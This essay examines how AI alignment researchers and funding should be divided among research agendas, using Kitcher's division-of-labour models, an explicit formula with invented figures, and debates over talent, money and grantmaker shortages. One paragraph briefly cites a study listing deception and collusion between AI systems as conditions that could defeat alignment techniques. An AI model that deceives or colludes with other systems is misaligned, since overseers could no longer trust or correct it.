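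Braun also wants to thank people even when many others could see at the time that their work would lead nowhere, provided it was not actively harmful. They may deserve thanks for their courage, but this is too generous, because harmless work can still have a large opportunity cost. Research that was a good bet in 2018 may also no longer be one in 2026, after eight years of evidence. One of Braun's critics appreciated that people had tried agent foundations in the past, but was not keen to encourage more of it. Those views are consistent, and only the second matters to a researcher deciding what to do next year.

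### Spreading people across agendas

Critics of premise 4 can also concede that one agenda looks better than another and still want people on both. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the classic version of this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule, who can either use X-rays or guess and build models. Everybody agrees that X-rays are more promising, so every chemist uses them. If model-building is the only method that would work, they never find the answer. Someone in charge of the whole community would have sent a few people to build models.

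Kitcher found that splitting a workforce between methods makes sense when the workforce is large, each method responds quickly to effort, and the methods are not too far apart in promise. Splitting helps because extra people on one method eventually add less and less. He also found an exception for methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people works on them. If the community is too small to exploit even one such method fully, everybody should join the best one.

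Invented figures show how these conditions apply to alignment. Suppose that a large agenda has a 30% chance of success and a tiny one has a 2% chance, and that they fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one works is 31.4%. If the tiny agenda's staff would raise the large agenda's chance only to 31%, they should stay where they are. They should move if the large agenda still has room to grow, so that they would raise its chance to 33%. They should also move if their own agenda could succeed only where the large one succeeds anyway, because then it adds nothing to the 30%. And they should move if their agenda's chance is only 0.5%, because keeping both agendas would then give 30.35%, which is less than the 31% they could reach by moving.

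The 2% could be an average of differing opinions rather than any one person's estimate. If a quarter of well-informed judges give the tiny agenda an 8% chance and the rest give it none, the average is 2%. This reasoning does not support an agenda that looks hopeless on every serious view of the problem, even if it is called insurance. Soares, who is pessimistic about agent foundations, wants far more effort there but would not want humanity to rely on it alone.

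Research agendas with different names can still fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safeguards which each fail a tenth of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always failed at the same time. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, had largely different ones. They conclude that research should often favour a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances over a more reliable one.

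They discuss safeguards that engineers use together, whereas Kitcher's methods are rival attempts at one answer, but shared failures weaken both kinds of protection. Their verdicts are tentative and sometimes contradict each other. For example, their table lists one technique, iterated amplification, as not vulnerable to deception or to collusion between AI systems, while their text warns that it may be prone to both. Still, they give good reason to doubt that spreading people over 70 agendas gives the field 70 times as much protection.

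Kitcher also assumed that people would recognise the right answer once somebody had it, as chemists can by checking a proposed structure. Alignment researchers have no such check, so the field might overlook a success on an unfashionable agenda. Work on that agenda would then offer no protection if the popular ones failed.

The timing of a move also matters. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied any option better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available, because they kept a variety of approaches going for longer. That supports moving people gradually, but not continuing every agenda indefinitely. It also applies much more to small agendas than to large ones. Closing agent foundations would free eight researchers but end a distinct approach, while interpretability could lose twelve people and still have 110.

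## How to estimate what a researcher would produce on a stronger agenda

Whether interpretability should give up those twelve people depends on what they would add elsewhere. The obvious estimate is the difference between what one more researcher would add to a strong agenda and to a weak one. If one more researcher adds 5 units of output a year to the strong agenda and 1 to the weak one, closing a place on the weak agenda seems to gain the field 4 units a year. A unit is what the last researcher on the weak agenda adds in a year. These figures and those in later examples are invented.

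The gap of 4 is too large because it assumes that the researcher is certain to join the strong agenda, works as well there as before, takes a place nobody else wanted and needs no help settling in. Dropping these assumptions one by one gives a formula that readers can fill in with their own figures.

### Closing one place

Suppose marginal output is five times as high on the strong agenda as on the weak one, and a specialist has spent five years on the weak agenda.

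If her place closes, she may join the strong agenda, apply and fail, or leave for a product team. Let *p* be the chance that she joins. According to 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, a typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants. An experienced researcher should do better and can apply to several teams, but *p* is rarely 1. The field loses her current 1 unit whatever she does next and gets the 5 units only if she joins, so with *p* = 0.5 the expected gain falls from 4 units to 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5.

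She may also be worse at the new work. Let *t* be the share of her output that she keeps. With *t* = 0.6, she adds 3 units to the strong agenda instead of 5, and the expected gain falls to 0.5. *t* depends on the time horizon. Someone who produces nothing for a year while retraining, then recovers completely, keeps 80% of her output over five years but only half over two. Someone who expects advanced AI very soon should therefore use a lower *t* than someone who expects a long wait, even if they agree about how fast she learns.

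She may also displace someone who would otherwise have filled her place. Let *d* be the chance of this, and *q* the other person's output as a share of hers. If *q* = 0.8, the other person would have produced 2.4 units, compared with her 3. If *d* = 0.5, the expected loss from displacement is half of 2.4, or 1.2, so her arrival adds only 1.8 units to the strong agenda in expectation. The expected change is now 0.5 × 1.8 − 1 = −0.1, a small loss.

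Finally, someone has to train her. Let *m* be the output that her new supervisors lose by doing so. It can matter a good deal where, as Nanda said, mentors' time is what limits growth. For a newcomer who can soon supervise others, *m* might even be negative. With *m* = 0.1, the result is a loss of 0.15 units. In full:

**Change in output = *p* × (*t* × *s* × (1 − *d* × *q*) − *m*) − *w***

A gap of 4 units has turned into a loss, though none of the assumptions was extreme.

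Suppose a recent fellow has not yet specialised and could join a team with an empty post. If *p* = 0.9, *t* = 0.9 and *d* = 0, with everything else the same, the change in output is 0.9 × (4.5 − 0.1) − 1 = 2.96 units, about three-quarters of the naive estimate.

The formula assumes that people who leave the field, or who lose a place in it to a newcomer, contribute nothing else to it. The assumption makes closing a place look worse than it is, because some of these people will find other useful work. The amount of this work matters mostly for people displaced by newcomers, who wanted to work on alignment in the first place.

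Because *p*, *t* and the displacement term multiply one another, modest doubts about each combine into a large doubt about the total. Raising *p* alone to 0.9 turns the loss of 0.15 in the specialist's case into a gain of 0.53. Raising *t* alone to 0.9 gives a gain of 0.3, and removing displacement alone gives 0.45. Making all three changes gives a gain of 2.96, far more than the separate improvements add up to. A funder who can find the specialist a definite post, pay for her retraining and add a place for her therefore achieves much more than one who does only one of these.

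### What the freed salaries would buy

Closing a place can also save money. If the researcher leaves the field, nobody there has to pay her. If she moves and displaces somebody, the field employs one person fewer than before. If she moves into a place that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field still pays a salary and saves nothing. So:

**Salaries freed = (1 − *p* + *p* × *d*) × salary**

At $300,000 a year, closing the specialist's place frees $225,000 on average, and closing the recent fellow's frees $30,000.

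| | Specialist | Recent fellow |
|---|---|---|
| *w*, marginal output on the weak agenda | 1 | 1 |
| *s*, marginal output on the strong agenda | 5 | 5 |
| *p*, chance of moving to the strong agenda | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| *t*, share of output kept | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *d*, chance of displacing somebody | 0.5 | 0 |
| *q*, displaced person's output relative to the mover's | 0.8 | does not matter |
| *m*, cost of supervision | 0.1 | 0.1 |
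| **Change in output** | **−0.15** | **+2.96** |
| **Salaries freed** | **$225,000** | **$30,000** |

To combine the two results, a funder needs to know what one more unit of output would cost by some other route. At $1 million a unit, the specialist's $225,000 buys 0.225 units, a net gain of 0.075 after subtracting the loss of 0.15. At $300,000 a unit, the same money buys 0.75 units, and the net gain is 0.6. Closing her place breaks even at $1.5 million a unit. If other projects cost more than that per unit, or if the money would go unspent because the funder has run out of good projects, she should stay where she is.

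Closing the specialist's place is a good idea only if money is useful elsewhere, because the whole benefit comes from saving her salary. It would be a mistake in a field with plenty of money and too few people, which is where the usual argument about weak agendas should be strongest. The recent fellow's case hardly depends on the price, since $30,000 buys at most 0.1 units and the move itself gains 2.96.

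At the lower price, a funder has other projects that are just as good for the money, because the weak agenda produces one unit for a salary of $300,000. The price rises when the only way to expand is to offer higher pay. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract one more. If it must give everyone the same rise to be fair, then at $300,000 each the existing staff cost another $300,000 and the newcomer costs $330,000. Hiring one more person therefore costs $630,000, so a unit of output that seemed to cost $300,000 costs more than twice as much.

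Who saves the money also matters. A foundation can give the specialist's salary to another alignment project, but an AI company that closes a safety post may spend the money on something other than alignment. The loss of 0.15 could then go without any offsetting gain in alignment work.

### Whether somebody else would have done the job

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a spreadsheet of imaginary applicants to test the common assumption that when hundreds apply for a post, the person hired makes little difference because the runner-up was nearly as good. The answer depended on how ability varies between people.

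If ability follows a normal distribution, as height does, the assumption is right. The gap between the two best applicants shrank as more people applied, levelling off at about 0.3 standard deviations. The result reversed when ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which most people are fairly close together but a few are many times better than the rest. With ability as unequal as 80,000 Hours first assumed, the gap grew as more people applied. A larger applicant pool contained more good runners-up, but it was also more likely to contain one person far ahead of everybody else.

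As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 people apply. If ability is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best applicant scores about 137 and the next about 132, so *q* is 0.96. In a very unequal log-normal pool (the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1), the best applicant produces about 12 times as much as the median one and the runner-up about 8.5 times as much, so *q* is 0.7. In the specialist's case, the loss is 0.27 units with the normal pool and 0.075 with the log-normal one.

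The number of posts matters too. If the team in the log-normal example is hiring ten people, the best applicant displaces whoever would otherwise have come tenth, since the runner-up gets a post anyway. The displaced applicant produces only about 3.7 times as much as the median applicant, so *q* is now 0.3 and the specialist's move gains 0.225 units. But a mover who only just gets in displaces someone almost equally productive. In the model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first two. 80,000 Hours thinks this explains why one organisation hiring ten people at once found it so hard to choose between applicants.

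Real applicants are probably more alike than the imaginary ones in 80,000 Hours' model, because people who would be terrible at a job seldom apply and the most able are looking for something more senior. Employers also make mistakes about whom to hire, and when 80,000 Hours added such mistakes to the model, the top choice's advantage shrank. 80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution real jobs resemble.

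Employers sometimes leave a post empty when their first choice turns it down. In that case, the first choice displaces no one by accepting, so *d* is zero however many other people applied. The number of applicants is therefore a poor guide to displacement, and it is better to ask the team what it would do if this person said no.

80,000 Hours also notes that a fully replaceable person can still do good by taking a job, since whoever would have taken it is free to do something else. That person may displace another, and so on, until someone fills an empty post or leaves the field. The field then loses only the output of the last person in the chain. The specialist moves and displaces somebody a quarter of the time, so her loss of 0.15 units would disappear if displaced people added an average of 0.6 units elsewhere. The last researcher on the weak agenda adds more than 0.6. The field would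 have to pay the displaced people, though, so less of the $225,000 would be left over.

### Dividing 600 people between two agendas

The formula estimates the effect of closing one place, and multiplying the result by a hundred would not give the effect of closing a hundred. As researchers move from the weak agenda to the strong one, *s* falls because others have already taken the best problems on the strong agenda, and *w* rises because fewer people are competing for the best problems on the weak one.

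Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute explained why research in a whole field should have diminishing returns. A field's problems often differ in difficulty by several factors of ten. If researchers solve them roughly from easiest to hardest, progress is approximately logarithmic, with each doubling of effort adding about the same amount. Other patterns are possible, and the choice among them makes a surprisingly large difference to the estimate.

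Suppose a field has 600 people, about the size of technical AI safety in McAleese's count, with 300 on each of two agendas. With the same number of people, the strong agenda always produces three times as much as the weak one. The table compares three ways an agenda's output might depend on its number of people, *n*.

| Output of the strong and weak agendas | Best split | Gain from the best split | Effect of moving everyone to the strong agenda |
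|---|---|---|---|
| 3*n* and *n* (constant returns) | 600 to 0 | +50% | +50% |
| 3√*n* and √*n* | 540 to 60 | +12% | +6% |
| 3 ln(1 + *n*) and ln(1 + *n*) | 450 to 150 | +2% | −16% |

In the middle row, the even split produces 4 × √300, or 69.3 units. The best split has 540 people on the stronger agenda and 60 on the weaker one, because one more person would then add the same amount to either. It produces 3√540 + √60, or 77.5 units. Moving the last 60 people to the stronger agenda as well would lower the total to 73.5, even though everyone agrees theirs is the weaker agenda.

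With constant returns, moving everyone to an agenda with a threefold advantage raises the field's total output by only 50%. Half the field was already on that agenda, producing three-quarters of the total, so the move triples only the remaining quarter. With square-root returns, the gain is smaller because the advantage shrinks as people switch. The first person to switch triples her output, and the last of the 240 who switch gains nothing. Together, the 240 produce about 85% more than before, which raises the field's total output by 12%.

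People who judge from a small cut can also underestimate how much research closing an agenda would lose. Under the square-root pattern, the last person on a 60-person agenda adds about half as much as the average person there. If a funder removes one place and barely notices the loss, closing the rest will still lose roughly twice as much research per person as the first cut did.

Kitcher measured success by the chance of finding an answer. In his simplest model, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* now stands for the best chance the method could ever have and *k* for how quickly it responds to extra workers. He also assumed, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods could not both succeed. The best number of people to put on the better method is then

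***n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k***

where *N* is the total number of workers. If the formula gives more than *N*, everyone should work on the better method.

Suppose that the strong agenda could reach a 30% chance of success and the weak one 10%, another threefold advantage. If *k* is 0.01, a hundred people are enough to realise 63% of an agenda's potential, and the best split of 600 people is about 355 on the strong agenda and 245 on the weak one, because the strong one is by then close to its limit. If *k* is 0.001, an agenda needs a thousand people to reach the same 63%, and all 600 should join the strong one. To decide how many people should work on each agenda, a funder therefore needs to know how crowded the agendas are as well as how much better one is than the other.

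Kitcher's other kind of method needs a critical mass of people, so returns do not diminish at first. Suppose an agenda needs 100 people to reach its full potential and has 10, which gives it 2.8% of that potential. One more person would add about 0.56 percentage points, while thirty more would add an average of 1.08 each. The formula for closing one place would then undervalue a small but promising agenda, because nobody gains much by being the first to join. Kitcher suggested that laboratories help, since a director who changes direction takes a whole group along. *The simple economics of research portfolios* argues for backing several projects at once, but it also makes an exception for increasing returns.

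### Whether researchers find the right split by themselves

If researchers already distribute themselves well, one more person adds about the same everywhere, so *s* is close to *w* and moving anyone would gain little. Kitcher showed that ambition might produce such a distribution. In his model, chemists care only about winning a prize, which goes to someone using the successful method. Each chemist has a better chance of winning with a method that fewer people use, so some choose the less promising one. With the figures used above (30%, 10% and *k* = 0.01), about 490 would choose the more promising method and 110 the other. The chance of success would be 36.4%, compared with 38.3% for the best split and 29.9% if everyone chose the more promising method.

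Scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and those who were a week behind get nothing, however hard they worked. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that this rule directs people efficiently when a second success would add little to the first. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) explains that, under this rule, the hope of success draws scientists towards promising projects, while the fear of being beaten sends some of them to projects with fewer rivals.

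The result depends heavily on what scientists know. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. Each scientist was rewarded for how much they added to a project's chance of success. The scientists sat at random points on a 35-by-35-unit surface, with opposite edges joined so that nobody was more than about 25 units from anybody else. When they could all see what everyone was doing, they divided sensibly between the projects. When they could see only as far as 12 units, most chose the easier project. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one, because nobody could see how crowded the easier one had become.

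In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later examined how seeking credit can leave far too many researchers on one programme. Credit can also go to the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021) gives the example of the checkerboard model of segregation, which is named after the economist Thomas Schelling. James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, based on ideas from his dissertation twenty years earlier. Rubin and Schneider argue that scientists credit whoever they have heard of, so prestige collects around people who are already well connected, which can draw researchers away from the best distribution across programmes.

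Alignment researchers are badly placed to rely on these incentives. Even the best public headcount puts almost a third of them under "miscellaneous", so researchers have only a rough idea of who is working on what. They also have no agreed test for success, which makes it hard to reward the first person to achieve it. *s* and *w* could therefore differ greatly, though this doesn't show which agendas have too many people.

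### When a few people produce most of the output

These models treat researchers as interchangeable. Kitcher acknowledged that he had left out differences in talent, which may be very large in research. 80,000 Hours observes that some academics have tens or even hundreds of thousands of citations, while most aspiring academics have few. Citations probably exaggerate the differences, since they measure attention as well as quality. Some evidence also suggests that output is normally distributed even in a job as complex as a doctor's. 80,000 Hours suspects that creative work such as research is much more unequal, but says it is uncertain about this.

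Researchers' output could differ greatly even if they don't differ greatly in any single skill. Suppose that a good result requires choosing a problem well, designing the right experiment, writing the code, interpreting the results and explaining them, and that these skills multiply, so weakness in any one reduces the value of the rest. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all five would produce more than seven times as much (1.5⁵).

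When researchers' output is this unequal, an estimate based on the average can even mistake a loss for a gain, or the reverse. Suppose ten researchers on a weak agenda produce 10 units a year, 5.5 from one of them and 0.5 from each of the others. The agenda closes, and five of the ten move to work that is five times as productive. Each keeps 60% of their output, so they produce three times as much as before. Supervising each of them takes 0.1 units of output, and there is no displacement. A funder who treats all ten as average researchers would expect a gain of 4.5 units.

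If the outstanding researcher is among the five who move, the movers' output rises from 7.5 units to 22.5. Subtracting supervision and the 10 units that the old agenda used to produce leaves the field with a gain of 12. If she is among the five who leave, the movers' output rises from 2.5 units to 7.5, and the same subtraction leaves a loss of 3. Both outcomes fit the same averages. The expected gain of 4.5 is halfway between them and is not itself a possible outcome.

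She may also be more or less likely to move than the others. Outstanding researchers find it easiest to get a place on another agenda, but they also get the best offers from outside the field. A funder also can't assume that she would keep the usual share of her output. Nanda suspected that some people are excellent only because their subfield suits them. If she kept 30% of her output and the other four movers kept 60% of theirs, the gain would fall from 12 units to 3.75. A survey that reported only the typical mover's 60% would miss most of this loss.

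Displacement matters less for outstanding researchers. If the specialist were 5.5 times as productive on both agendas and the person she might displace were unchanged, she would add 16.5 units to the strong agenda, compared with that person's 2.4. Closing her place would then gain 2.1 units on average instead of losing 0.15, even though she would still have only an even chance of moving and would still keep just 60% of her output.

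Unequal ability also makes it risky to estimate *s* and *w* from past results. An agenda that attracts the best researchers can have an impressive record even if its problems are no more promising than others. If its researchers are twice as capable as those on a weak agenda and produce six times as much per person, the agenda itself accounts for only a threefold difference, so an ordinary researcher who moves there should expect to triple her output at most. If the best people then leave the weak agenda, its average output falls and it looks even weaker, though its problems haven't changed.

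A useful estimate compares the same person's output on each agenda. Nobody can do this very precisely, but for a small agenda it may be enough to ask where the two or three people who produce most of the work would go, whom they would replace, and how much their strengths depend on the problem they are working on now.

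## Whether the field is short of people or of money

Two numbers in such an estimate, the chance that the researcher displaces somebody and what her old salary would buy, depend more on whether the field is short of people or of money than on the researcher herself. People in AI safety have argued about which is scarcer for over a decade, and the answer has changed with the funding.

### What leaders said a colleague was worth

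80,000 Hours began promoting the idea of "talent gaps" in 2015. Large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had been moving into work on AI and other catastrophic risks since about 2014, and demand for people to fill certain jobs rose faster than the supply. 80,000 Hours concluded that anyone well suited to one of these jobs would usually do more good there than by earning a high salary elsewhere and donating part of it.

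*What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) tried to put a price on the talent gap by surveying 38 people, mostly from 17 organisations in the effective altruism movement. Respondents thought of a typical recent hire and named the sum that would make up for that person being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for the next three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. The means were $7.6 million and $1.2 million, but one extreme answer accounted for about half of the senior figure.

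The organisations also rated their shortage of talent at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their shortage of funding at 1.2. The median respondent expected to do 28% more good with twice the funding, and 40% more with twice the pool of good applicants. The 2018 ratings were similar, at 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding. Leaders were again usually willing to give up over $1 million in donations for the right senior person and several hundred thousand for a junior one.

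These figures are weak evidence about alignment in particular. The organisations included charity evaluators and an animal welfare think tank, and only a few, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, did alignment research. When respondents listed the skills they needed, machine learning ranked equal with operations and well below management. Many respondents also answered quickly, and a good number got one of the harder questions backwards.

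Readers also found it odd that organisations that valued their staff so highly were hiring slowly, perhaps 30 to 50 people between them in a year, and rejecting applicants who looked well qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) that its question had measured the value of people whom the organisations had already found, trained and learned to trust. A new recruit would first take up a lot of senior staff's time, and might not work out. A small group can absorb only a few new people a year, so it may value each position highly and still turn good candidates away.

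This explains the slow hiring, but it makes the dollar figures much less useful. Somebody deciding whether to apply wants to know what the *next* hire is worth, and every cost listed in the reply lowers that value. 80,000 Hours also conceded that an organisation with no good use for extra donations might name an enormous sum for an ordinary employee. The person who wrote the survey question agreed that the framing was probably a mistake.

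Commenters suggested better descriptions. One thought that the groups lacked the capacity to use the available talent, since a group short of money can at least spend what it receives. Another said the situation differed by seniority. Organisations would take almost anyone who could run a research group, because such a person needs little management, but able juniors would always outnumber the places because nobody can train dozens at once. 80,000 Hours later advised against talking about "talent" in general. It named the AI field's needs more specifically, such as machine learning researchers able to do field-defining work on safety, and people who could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. It also warned that such shortages can change quickly.

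FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. Grantmakers had previously told Wentworth that they lacked good projects rather than money, but in 2023 he reported that funding now limited alignment grantmaking. Researchers were as able as before, but the field could pay fewer of them. When a researcher worked on a weak agenda, the field therefore lost less from the misuse of their talent and more from spending grant money that could have supported someone else.

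The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to many individual researchers, lacked both money and people to assess applications, according to a 2023 post by Asya Bergal. Zurek (2026) cites the post in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of evidence on hiring.

### Many juniors, few supervisors

By 2025 employers were again complaining about a shortage of people. In the last quarter of that year, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They said there were plenty of talented juniors but very few senior people able to supervise them. Even organisations with money could not grow quickly, because each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well.

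Employers respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision. A bad hire would waste time they cannot spare, so they give more weight to references from researchers they know than to publications or interviews. Teichman's interviewees considered research taste perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop.

MATS has an interest in reporting a shortage because it raises money to train junior researchers. But this finding is unflattering to a training fellowship, since it suggests that employers already have more promising juniors than they can use. A bigger concern is that Teichman synthesised his impressions of the interviews and did not count answers, so the study can show that the complaint is common but not how many posts are empty.

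The 2024 study that it updates, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, drew on 31 interviews and found that needs varied with an organisation's size. AI companies wanted experienced people who could work through a backlog of experiments. Groups with fewer than ten staff also wanted experimenters, while groups of 10 to 30 prioritised people who could communicate and manage. In late 2025 employers still preferred people who could run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. However, most of the technical organisations expected people who start new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine work.

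The supply of juniors has become large. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If McAleese's growth rate still holds, the technical field will add about 160 full-time posts over the coming year, or one for every 12 to 15 fellows. There are probably fewer fellows competing for each post than this, because McAleese's count misses some employers, some people complete more than one fellowship, and others go back to a degree or an existing job. But even with three times as many new posts, there would be four or five fellows for each.

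The acceptance rate is weaker evidence than the number of fellows. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' article about talent gaps pointed out that Walmart in Washington accepts about 2.6% of its applicants, so a low rate does not prove that strong people are being wasted. The same people may also apply to five fellowships and be rejected by four. Zurek reports that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

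Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. The remaining applicants may not be good enough, but Zurek suspects that programmes also miss good ones. Some programmes receive thousands of applications for each intake, which leaves little time to read each one, and even the best assessment methods predict performance only moderately well. Teichman's interviewees had similar doubts about their own methods. Some proposed four-week work trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many candidates but give up the research that a longer fellowship produces.

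Employers may be causing part of the shortage of senior researchers themselves if they cannot recognise good candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study from 2026, describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and operations. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. Employers that rely on references from known safety researchers will struggle to judge such people, however capable they are. But few of them could supervise alignment research when they start, so recruiting them would ease the shortage of managers more than the shortage of people with research taste.

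Some large organisations told Teichman that they had room for more people but that internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring. In such a company, posts are scarce. A researcher's time on a weak agenda there may have a high opportunity cost even if hundreds of able people want to join, because none of them can be hired until someone leaves or the company raises its limit.

### Jobs that good pay has not filled

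METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do and what risks they pose, is the clearest case of an employer with money but too few people. According to the Chinese news site Jinrongjie (2026), its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in mid-2026 that the biggest bottleneck in AI safety research was people, not money. METR had 35 staff and ideally wanted to be many times larger. It could already raise the money it needed, but advertising jobs at up to $503,000 a year had not ended the shortage. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, and he would be happy to see the field grow tenfold.

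But some employers pay even more than $503,000. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that it cannot offer shares. Shares at those companies can be worth more than the salary. Painter also expected more company staff to join METR if governments set up a clear system of regulation. METR's shortage of people is therefore partly due to pay. It could probably hire more people by offering much more, but many of them would come from other safety teams, so the field would gain less than METR. Goolsbee found much the same when extra government money raised the pay of existing scientists.

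New laws could make people with METR's skills even scarcer. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026), Irwin describes a Massachusetts bill that would require outside auditors to check every year whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, and to evaluate the catastrophic risks of their models roughly every four months. There are too few qualified people to do this. Much of the work resembles METR's, so at first the auditors would recruit from the same small group. Nat Purser, whose nonprofit designs standards for these audits, thinks a concerted effort can overcome this shortage.

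Some of the roles that are hard to fill don't require a researcher. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* singles out research managers, who help other people do research and keep projects on course. Former project managers and executive coaches can do this well without being great researchers, but people drawn to AI safety usually want to do research themselves. Zurek reports a similar shortage of senior operations staff, such as a head of operations who could set up hiring and management for a growing team. Employers want both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly find candidates with only one of the two.

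Security specialists also seem hard to find. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills, according to an analysis that Zurek cites, yet very few programmes train people for this work. The evidence on policy jobs is thin, and much of it dates from 2023. There is also no solid count of the founders or leaders the field lacks, though Zurek has heard of several organisations that took a long time to find a leader.

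A weakness of this record is that most of it comes from a few organisations that publish a great deal, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving, and both benefit when more people apply. One rejected applicant wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that organisations advertise a desperate shortage, reject nearly everyone, and then explain that they lacked the funding to take more. That is one angry account, but it fits the evidence on fellowships better than the claim that the field is short of talent.

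### The dispute over grantmakers

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argued that the most serious shortage was of grantmakers. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but relied on a tiny number of advisers to find projects. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion that year from its main funder, Good Ventures, to AI work of every kind. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

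Total funding is large compared with the research workforce. At $300,000 each, the roughly 770 technical researchers implied by McAleese's growth rate would cost $231 million a year, less than a quarter of the $1 billion. The $1 billion also has to cover policy, training and computing, and some of it funds work far from alignment, but a general lack of money cannot explain why the technical field is no larger.

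Muehlhauser divided grantmaking into assessing applications, renewing old grants, and creating new organisations. To create one, a grantmaker identifies a gap, finds a founder and helps the project start. Coefficient Giving was moving towards this third kind of work, which takes far more staff time per dollar spent, and had closed a call for proposals to make room for it.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has made grants part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, saw no reason to leave the money unspent. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people from the community for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars using common sense. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't.

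Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation may still have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want a second funder to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. It may have a use for more money, but not a good enough one. Or it may have grown recently, and nobody has had time to reassess it. He added that private information made him pessimistic about some of the other fund's grants, and that his team's new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations.

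His reply partly concedes the point, since an organisation that wants a second funder is short of money. Zurek similarly observes that Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, will not fund whole groups of projects because of constraints on its public position, so good work outside those limits can struggle. But organisations are also waiting for someone to assess them, which supports Muehlhauser's claim. METR was also a poor example for Alexander to choose, because Barnes was soon saying that it could raise all the money it needed. A reader noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not at the level he had in mind.

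Marcus Abramovitch, another reader, questioned whether the field needs so many grantmakers. He extrapolated McAleese's estimates to about 1,400 people in AI safety, technical and otherwise, and assumed there were 50 full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 people. If the average organisation has about ten people, each grantmaker would cover only about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grants, and many grants are simple renewals. He speculated that grantmakers may be more talented than the average person they fund, so perhaps some of them should do the work directly.

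A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was better to compare with the people who *could* be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. The grantmaker argued that creating organisations brings new people into the field, so the current headcount misses much of the work. Abramovitch was unconvinced, arguing that the number of people who could in principle join is almost unlimited, and that a large amount of unspent money might mean the field needs more people to run projects rather than more people to choose them.

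Aaron Scher set out four cases, depending on whether strong applicants and money are each plentiful. He thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, more grantmakers help only if they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist, and he had seen no evidence that they can do so reliably. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with this approach but gave no figures. Other readers thought Coefficient Giving could simply check grants less thoroughly, and Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, said grantmakers across the field were already checking them less thoroughly than a year earlier.

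The response to the hiring round weakens the claim that few people want the job. In May, Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because of "insufficient applications". In June, an applicant posted a rejection email that put the number of applications at over 1,500, for roles that also covered other catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser had already explained that Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than planned, because too few applicants reach its standard and managers have little time to train people. He said that it had hired successful grantmakers straight from university, but could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Grantmaking therefore has much the same problem as research, with many people trying to enter and too few to supervise those who get in.

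Muehlhauser's $30 million also overstates what one more grantmaker adds, because most of the money would still be available a year later. In 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey, the median organisation valued $100 now as much as $114 in a year. At that rate, spending $30 million a year sooner is worth about $4 million. This is still far more than a salary, and anyone who expects AI to transform research within a year or two should put the value much higher. But the estimate assumes that the grants are good.

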